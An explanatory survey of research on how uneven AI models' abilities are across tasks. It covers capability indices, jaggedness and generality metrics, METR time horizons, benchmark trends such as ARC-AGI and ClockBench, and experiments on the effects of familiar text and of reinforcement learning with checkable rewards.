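The formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledge that this is false and say they chose it for simplicity. The formula fit their 179 models and 38 benchmarks fairly well, accounting for an average of 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. A model's number also predicted the length of the tasks it could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. But ability numbers and task lengths have both risen over time, so they would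 agree to some extent anyway.

Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does better at mathematics than its overall performance would suggest. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace, so these indices cannot show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at programming.

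### What remains after general capability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a second dimension in the data behind the index. The first principal component explained about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The second was only just larger than would be expected by chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics.

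The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the joke in the title. The five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues noticed a related pattern in the errors of their single-number model. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the contrast may not apply to later ones.

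Epoch AI describes two possible explanations of the general dimension. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Either would make scores rise together, just as Spearman's and Thomson's theories predict correlated scores in people.

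Epoch sees the second dimension as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for this explanation, although that training might improve other skills too. If the contingent explanation is right, developers will have to pay for each improvement separately, and models will fall behind on the tasks developers neglect.

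### Similar data, related models and similar tests

Similar training data could also produce a strong common factor. If all developers used the same mixture of text and differed only in how much computing power they used, their models would differ mainly in overall level, and one factor would describe them well. If one developer trained mostly on law and another mostly on chemistry, the model that was best at law might be mediocre at chemistry. None of these studies measured how similar the models' training data was, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

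Leaderboards often list several versions of one model, which are not independent evidence. Duplicates did not create the factor in Zhu's data, however. Keeping one version of each model left 89 models and raised the first factor's share from 74.5 to 90.2 percent. Many of these models still come from the same developers, so the sample contains less independent information than 89 unrelated models would.

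The studies also share many of their scores:

| Study | Models | Tests | Source of scores | First factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Open LLM Leaderboard | 66% of total variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | Open LLM Leaderboard and EvalPlus | about 80% of total variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Artificial Analysis | 75% of total variance |
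| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Artificial Analysis | 79% of total variance |

The four results are therefore closer to two independent findings than to four. The choice of tests also affects the results. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over the number of factors partly to a lack of diversity in the tests, and notes that psychologists took decades to assemble a set that covered most aspects of human intelligence. Zhu's main analysis left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had taken it. In Epoch's more varied collection, the first component explained only about half the variance, although differences in method may account for some of the gap.

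Similarity between tests is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Epoch AI also compared benchmarks within and across four categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. If the factor came only from near-duplicate tests, the correlation across categories should have been much lower, although mathematics and coding are fairly close to each other.

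### What a common factor can show

For general-purpose language models on ordinary benchmarks, the middle claim is false. A model that does well on one test will usually do well on another, even when the tests belong to different categories. The correlation is weaker among models of similar size, but Kearns's figure of 0.48 is still about as high as the correlation between two typical mental tests in people. The finding does not extend to narrow systems such as Stockfish, which are not in these tables, or to kinds of work that the benchmarks omit.

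Systems A, B and C fitted a common factor perfectly although each was uneven across tasks, so a common factor cannot show that any model is equally good at everything.

Epoch's formula allows the same thing. Suppose a physics benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a clock-reading benchmark has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.15. A model with an index of 150 should score 95 percent on physics and 50 percent on clocks. If it does, the single index number has predicted both scores exactly, even though the clock benchmark is rated as harder than the physics one. Most adults would find that ranking absurd, but the calculation doesn't take human performance into account.

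## Measuring how uneven an AI system is

To tell whether a model is better at physics than at reading clocks by human standards, researchers must put both scores on the same human scale. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to do this and to reduce a model's profile to one number, the jaggedness index. They work at Google DeepMind, and Meredith Ringel Morris also led the earlier paper on levels of AGI.

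### The jaggedness index

For each task, Morris and colleagues count how many standard deviations the model's score lies above or below the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average for people, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. Any value above a limit C becomes C, and any value below −C becomes −C, so that one extraordinary score cannot swamp the rest. They suggest a limit of 3. The index is the standard deviation of the model's own z-values:

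J = √[Σ(z − z̄)² / N]

N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the z-values. J is 0 if the model's performance is the same relative to people on every task, so a model can do much worse than people on all of them and still have a J of 0.

Their example uses two tests: AIME, a 15-question American mathematics contest for strong school pupils, and ARC-AGI-1, the original set of François Chollet's visual puzzles. The last row of the table adds an imaginary model with perfect marks.

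| | AIME 2025 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Perfect marks | 15 | 2.50 | 100% | 1.57 | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-values. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because Gemini 3 Pro was much better than its predecessor at the puzzles but only slightly better at mathematics, where the predecessor had little room to improve.

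For a rough comparison with individual people, suppose their scores on two tests correlate at 0.45, as is typical of mental tests, and follow a bell curve. Their J would then average about 0.42. About one person in twelve would reach Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, but only one in 240 would reach the older model's 1.50. On these assumptions, the older model was more uneven than almost anyone, while the newer one was within the ordinary human range. The average also rises with the number of tests, to about 0.68 for ten tests with the same correlations, so indices based on different numbers of tests are not comparable.

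### Ceilings, tasks, people and tools

A model that answers everything correctly still gets a J of 0.47, because full marks are 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in the mathematics contest but only 1.57 above it on the puzzles. To match its mathematics result, the model would need to score 121 percent on the puzzles. If it solved every puzzle but got only about 11.7 of the 15 mathematics questions right, its J would be 0, so getting worse at mathematics would make it look more even. Lowering the limit C to 1.5 would fix this, but the index would then ignore all differences within roughly the top 7 percent of people.

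The choice of tasks matters even more. If Morris and colleagues had replaced the puzzles with a second mathematics contest, J would probably have been close to 0 for both models. They describe choosing tasks by cognitive ability, by practical skill, or by what people use AI for. None of these gives an obvious list. Psychologists' schemes have only ten to twenty broad abilities, but success on tests of these abilities may not carry over to useful work. A European catalogue of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries, so someone has to choose among them, and Morris and colleagues concede that the choice may not be fully principled.

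The two tests also have different human comparison groups. Pupils qualify for AIME by doing well in an earlier contest, so the example compares the models' mathematics with that of talented teenagers and their puzzle-solving with that of a much less select group. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would presumably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is more even either way, but the measured unevenness depends heavily on which people the researchers choose for comparison.

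Finally, the method compares a model alone with people who have no help. In practice both may have calculators and search engines, and Morris and colleagues suggest measuring complete systems separately. They present the index as a method and the two Gemini scores as an illustration, and two tests can support little more than that.

### Ten areas of ability

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give a broader list in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide this into ten areas based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100.

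| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total doubled, but the scores did not become more even. Their standard deviation across the ten areas rose from 2.7 points to 3.1, because GPT-5 reached full marks in two areas while the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. Tests of storage include summarising a draft that the user showed the model yesterday and recalling what a film from last weekend was about. In memory retrieval, both models earned marks only for producing ideas and words fluently, and got none of the 4 points available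 for avoiding invented facts.

Developers can partly make up for these weaknesses by putting a long record of earlier work into the model's input, or by letting it search for facts it might otherwise invent. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that they disguise the underlying gap, since rereading everything takes a lot of computation and does not scale to weeks of work. But people also keep diaries and look things up, so it is debatable how much help a test should disallow.

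Giving the ten areas equal weight is another debatable choice. A model with full marks in nine areas and zero for storing memories would score 90, yet it would forget every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. But if the total were the lowest of the ten area scores, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, and the measure would not show two years of obvious progress.

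*A Definition of AGI* describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions, so graders use their judgement and the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train a model for the test, but two graders may score the same model differently. In August 2026, the paper's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Profiles inferred from thousands of questions

Most questions need several abilities at once, so a wrong answer does not show which one was lacking. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the missing ability statistically. They had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each of 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks required each of 18 abilities. They dropped two abilities on which the models hardly agreed and grouped the other 16 into eight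 clusters of abilities that tended to occur together.

For each ability a question needs, the statistical model subtracts the demand from the system's level to get a margin, m. It then combines the margins into a probability of success:

log-odds of success = α − log(average of e^(−m))

The constant α is the same for all systems. Because e^(−m) grows quickly as m falls below zero, the ability with the lowest margin counts most. Suppose α is 0 and a question needs two abilities, with margins of 3.59 and −0.71. The formula predicts success 49 percent of the time, whereas a plain average of the margins would predict 81 percent. The researchers work backwards from a system's right and wrong answers to find the ability levels that best fit them.

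They tested six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI. The table gives the averages.

| Ability cluster | Inferred level | Accuracy on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts and meanings) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% |
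| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence (things still exist when out of sight) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

The accuracies in the right-hand column are mostly within a few points of one another, so the very large differences in inferred levels come from how the statistical model attributes each failure to an ability. Prunty and colleagues checked the method on 20 simulated systems and recovered the shapes of their profiles well, with a correlation of 0.92 between the true and estimated values. But they generated the simulated answers with the same formula they used to analyse them, so the check does not show that real systems follow that formula.

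It is also risky to conclude that these systems are better at semantic memory than at object permanence. The raters used a separate scale for each ability, and Prunty and colleagues do not assume that a demand of 4 on one scale equals a demand of 4 on another. People did not answer the same questions either, so the profile shows unevenness on the researchers' scales, not relative to human performance.

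Comparisons between systems on a single ability are safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 on action planning, far ahead of the next system's 2.37, while the systems differed much less on knowledge and language. All six still had similarly shaped profiles. Planning was also among the abilities that mattered most to the 410 employees surveyed about their work, so most of these systems were weak at something many jobs need.

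### Separating breadth from level

A profile's spread and its average are both useful, but neither shows whether a system can be relied on for easy tasks. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo, who also worked on the workplace study, and his colleagues proposed a generality metric based on difficulty. They plot the share of tasks that an agent solves at each level of difficulty. The area under that curve is the agent's capability. Generality measures how sharply the curve drops:

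generality = 1 / √(2 × ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

Here h is difficulty and ψ(h) is the share of tasks the agent solves at that difficulty. Two invented agents show the difference:

| | Difficulty 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | Capability | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 100% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Agent Q | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2 | 0.5 |

Both agents solve half of all the tasks. P solves nearly everything up to a certain difficulty and little beyond it, so it counts as more general. Q solves some very hard tasks and fails many easy ones. But the metric cannot show why Q fails. Q might be perfect in half the domains and useless in the others, or it might make random mistakes in all of them.

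The result depends on how researchers define difficulty. A model that solves Olympiad problems but misreads clocks resembles Q if difficulty is judged by human standards. If difficulty instead means how often AI models fail, as in Epoch AI's index, clock reading counts as hard and the same model may look like P. The metric is useful for assessing human-like breadth only when the difficulty ratings come from people.

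### How long a task each domain allows

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used human working time as the scale. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. Leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, the formula is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

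Here h is the horizon, t is the task's length, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes should succeed on 77 percent of 25-minute tasks and 35 percent of 200-minute tasks.

The leading models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by reading the screen and clicking. A single weak skill may explain much of this gap, since the makers of one computer-use test traced 75 percent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR could not calculate a horizon for questions about videos, because a video's length had little to do with how hard the questions were.

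Horizons for computer use were doubling about as fast as those for programming. If that continued, the ratio between them would stay the same. A 100-minute horizon for programming and a 2-minute horizon for computer use would become 800 and 16 minutes after three doublings, and computer use would reach any given horizon about two years after programming did. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. In 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, so the ratio between the two would grow by a factor of 16.

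These ratios are hard to interpret because difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Difficulty therefore increased much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time. A fifty-fold gap between domains could mean a large or small difference in difficulty, depending on which task lengths it spans.

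The benchmarks are also a biased sample of work. They leave out most of what managers and nurses do, and METR expects them to be easier than real tasks in the same domain because researchers favour tasks that are cheap to run and easy to score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR's tasks rarely penalise mistakes or involve other agents, and that its human completion times come from a small and unrepresentative group. These objections mostly suggest that the true spread is wider than the measured one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likewise predicts that horizons for all economically valuable tasks will differ by several orders of magnitude.

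*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR's next large update, appeared in November 2026 and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities but were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks have no horizon in minutes, so they cannot extend the 2025 comparison. Still, the results suggest that the largest gaps may now be in work that can't be checked automatically.

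### Whether the gaps close

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of Chollet's puzzles, is the clearest case of a gap that closed. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3 percent in May 2025. That slightly understates the starting point, because AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2* lists 8.6 percent for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released that month, and 9.9 percent for GPT-5 in August. By the following spring, GPT-5.5 had reached 85 percent at $1.87 per puzzle, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*. Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026) put its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 92 percent.

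Clock reading has improved more slowly. ClockBench tests whether models can read a clock, add or subtract time, turn one of the hands, and convert the time to another zone. Some of its clocks show impossible times, which the model has to notice. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported that when the test came out in 2025, people were right 89.1 percent of the time and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13.3 percent. It also reported a median error of 3 minutes for people and an hour for the best model.

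The best model in the 2026 AI Index read analogue clocks correctly 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent for people, according to R&D World. The gap had shrunk from 76 points to 40. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.4 High and gives its score as 50.6 percent. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so the current gap may well be smaller.

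ARC puzzles and clock reading both appear to test visual reasoning, yet progress on one did not bring equal progress on the other. One likely reason is that models usually receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers but clocks as pictures. This is a reason not to treat any single test as a measure of a whole ability.

### New weaknesses, or new searches for them

As models approached the top score on ARC-AGI-2, its makers released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must discover without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but the best model scored about 0.5 percent. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize searched the two models' recorded reasoning for the causes of their failures. By August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was far ahead of other models on these games, according to Green Flag Digital.

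The test's designers wanted games that people could solve and machines could not, and they succeeded, so the low scores of March 2026 do not mean that models had become more uneven. METR makes the same point about visual puzzles, which may not represent useful work and some of which their makers designed to be harder for AI than for people.

A search of this kind can make unevenness look permanent. Suppose a model fails at 100 of 1,000 tasks that people find easy, its successor fails at 50, and the next model at 25. If testers publish ten failures for each model, readers will see the same number every time, even though three quarters of the weaknesses have gone. Benchmarks may have the opposite bias. METR suspects that researchers tend to build them in domains where progress is about to happen, which would make gaps seem to close faster than they generally do.

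Unevenness is also hard to measure because tests are replaced so quickly. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the 2026 AI Index, reports that models reach top scores within months on evaluations meant to last for years, so testers move on to harder tasks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models reached 93 percent in 2025, against 81.2 percent for human experts. R&D World contrasts this with PaperArena, a test of research skills, where the best system scored 38.8 percent and experts with doctorates scored 83.5 percent. The best systems also scored below 20 percent at replicating astrophysics papers. These weaknesses became visible only recently, but older models had them too. GPT-4, for example, could not have replicated an astrophysics paper.

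The best way to settle the matter would be to draw tasks at random from a list fixed in advance and give all of them to each new generation of models. The existing evidence of this kind is thin and mixed. Gemini's performance became more even on two tests, while the spread in performance of OpenAI's models across ten areas grew slightly. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last but acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models' performance on real research tasks is falling further behind forecasts based on benchmarks. But this gap is between performance and forecasts, so it could grow even while models improved at both research tasks and benchmarks.

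A truly new weakness would be a task that an older or simpler model could do and a newer or more elaborate one could not. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, which tests how well models read clocks, has some possible examples, in which versions meant to be better at hard problems did much worse. The chat version of GPT-5 scored 32.8 percent, while GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting both scored 11.1 percent. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4 percent in its ordinary version and 14.4 percent in the version that reasons at length before answering. A ranking of finished models cannot show whether the additional reasoning caused the lower scores, because developers may also have trained the versions differently.

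## Experiments on why language models are uneven

An experiment can isolate a cause of unevenness if it keeps the model the same and changes one feature of the task, or keeps the tasks the same and changes one feature of the training. Researchers have done both, and they have good evidence for several causes, but for others they have little more than a plausible explanation.

### Familiar answers

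A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, a procedure called autoregression. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that this training would make models do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks that have nothing to do with probability.

One test used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, "dog" becomes "qbt". Decoding takes the same steps for every message. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

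An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that decoding a word favours the right answer over a wrong one by 10 to 1, but the wrong word is 50 times as common in that kind of sentence. If the model combines the two, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. Considering how common a word is makes sense when reading a smudged letter, but not when decoding a cipher, where the rule determines each word exactly.

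OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave a preview version some of the same tests. It did much better than its predecessors, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. It also used more tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) when the answer was unlikely.

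### Familiar tasks

Some tasks are rarer in the training text than others but no harder. For example, people often form acronyms from the first letters of words and almost never from the second letters. Models before o1 were much worse at the rare variants of such tasks, but o1 scored 100 percent on first letters and 99.9 percent on second letters.

The gap between common and rare tasks returned when the tasks were harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the correct answer was unlikely, it decoded messages that used the common shift of 13 better than those that used the rare shift of 12. A model can therefore score near-perfectly on easy versions of a common and a rare task, yet do worse on the rare one when both are harder.

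*Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that instructions could reduce this weakness. The method generates a set of instructions for a task. These helped models most with the less common shifts, possibly because they explained how to continue from Z back to A. The models tested could apparently carry out the procedure but did not always do so without the instructions.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the usual conditions of 11 familiar tasks. For example, 35 + 28 is 63 in ordinary arithmetic but 64 in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten, because 5 + 8 makes one nine with four left over. Someone who understands carrying needs to change only that one number. GPT-4 did consistently and substantially worse on the altered tasks, although it still had some success.

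*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) treats such drops as evidence that models have limited ability to apply what they know in new settings. But most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, and the market children in Kolkata often failed written versions of sums they could do at work. The results are evidence of partial transfer, but they don't show that models transfer less than people do unless people take the same tests.

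Reasoning models have the same problem. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found that changing one phrase in a primary-school problem could reduce the performance of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by 60 percent. Part of this drop may occur because the models treat the altered phrase as a misprint, as a human reader might. *The Illusion of What If* (August 2026) tested how well six newer models could follow the consequences of an imaginary change through a long scenario. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, perhaps because the mechanisms in them are more stable. Long scenarios like these are hard in several ways at once, so the results are weaker evidence about the effect of familiarity than results on altered primary-school problems.

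A model can also fail because it mistakes a new task for a familiar one. The ARC Prize Foundation studied failures on ARC-AGI-3 and found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Frogger, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted its moves. Both models scored below 1 percent. In September 2026 the foundation reported a score of 62.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under its standard conditions, so this weakness has at least shrunk a great deal.

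### Unfamiliar programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 short programming problems in Python and JavaScript, then in five obscure languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has eight single-symbol commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing their contents. All the languages can express the same calculations, so the problems remained solvable. The models received full documentation for each language, and in some conditions they could revise a program up to five times after seeing its output.

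*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) later repeated the test on four of the languages with coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. The agents could test their work any number of times before submitting it.

| Language | GitHub repositories labelled with it | Best model, up to five revisions | GPT-5.4 as a coding agent |
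|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | not in the test |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not in the test |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

The fall from 100 percent to 11.2 percent or less is probably due partly to models' dependence on familiar material and partly to the difficulty of these languages. They are hard by design, and a human programmer would struggle with them too. Among the five, scores also don't rise consistently with the number of repositories. Models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, even though Brainfuck has more than 20 times as many repositories.

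The best agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it themselves. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a handwritten Brainfuck program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-byte program that passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this method, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79.

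A model can therefore solve an unfamiliar task if it finds a way to use a familiar skill. Weaker agents did not benefit from written advice to do this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the advice. It solved 64 when the researchers supplied a library of Python helper code, so it evidently needed working code more than the idea.

The experiment also bears on the middle claim, because for two models, skill at common work did not predict skill at uncommon work. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 scored 78.2 and 76.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary programming, but averaged 99.7 and 11.3 percent over the four obscure languages.

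### Misleading details

Irrelevant remarks in a question can make a language model fail at a problem it could otherwise solve. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added such remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of them are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The added remarks lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview and by about 65 for a small Microsoft model.

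Almost every number in a school exercise matters, and the models were trained on thousands of these exercises. Their mistaken use of the five may therefore be another effect of familiar text. Those models are long out of date, but in February 2026 their successors got a much simpler question wrong.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that a Mastodon user told four chat assistants he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four advised him to walk. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models on the question, and only five correctly answered "drive" in repeated trials.

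In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined seven models whose internal probabilities can be inspected, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They measured each model's preference as the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "walk" to the probability of "drive". Six of the seven preferred walking in every wording of the car-wash question, with average scores from 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1) to 13.8 (about a million to 1).

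The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. The results roughly fitted this formula:

preference for walking to the car wash = preference for walking to the coffee shop − a constant

Needing the car only lowered the models' preference for walking by a roughly fixed amount, and the six models switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. A model that treated the car as essential would prefer driving at every distance. The larger GPT-OSS model answered correctly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Its score was only 0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away, so subtracting the constant of 2.5 left it in favour of driving.

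Li and colleagues also replaced the distance or the goal with other words to see which mattered more. With contradictory words, the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as the goal. With neutral words, it had 1.2 to 19 times as much, so they did not base their conclusions on these ratios.

A model might also answer the car-wash question correctly only because it says "drive" to everything. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, reversed the sensible choice. The table shows results for four of the ten models tested in July 2026. The last column is the first figure minus the second, so a perfect model would score 100 points.

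| | Respects the hidden condition when it applies | Acts on it when it does not apply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

The human figures overstate how well people do, because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. Still, nine of the ten models were less discriminating than the raters. The models did worst when an object had to be in a particular place, as in the car-wash question. GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47 percent of the time on such questions. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models gave the correct answer, "drive", an average of 46 percent of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the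 problem clearly persisted after it was publicised.

The text around a question also affects whether a model answers it correctly. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when its only instructions were to reason in a set order, and every answer mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt written for a commercial product, the model was right in 0 to 30 percent of trials. It evidently had the knowledge in both cases but usually failed to use it with the longer prompt.

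### Rewards for answers that a computer can check

After learning to predict text, most leading models go through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. This is easiest for tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics, where it can compare the final answer with a known solution, and programming, where it can run tests on the code. It is harder for poems or career advice, which a program cannot check in this way.

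In a common version of the method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the procedure compares every attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The procedure makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. After many rounds, the model solves that kind of problem more reliably.

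If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has about an 8 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight. The method therefore works best on problems the model already solves occasionally. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported that models trained this way solved more problems on the first attempt, but that the original models solved more when both had a very large number of attempts. The training had apparently made existing abilities more reliable without adding many new ones.

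At the end of 2025, Karpathy described this kind of training as a central cause of jaggedness. He wrote that models "spike" in ability around the domains where answers can be checked. He also compared models with the human brain. The two should have different strengths, because evolution shaped the brain for survival in a group, while developers shape models to imitate text, solve puzzles for rewards and please users.

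METR's finding that models are weaker at tasks needing judgement than at coding fits this account. But programming also has plentiful text, many paying customers and good benchmarks, any of which could explain progress there. Training a model in one domain and measuring how its performance changes in others provides better evidence.

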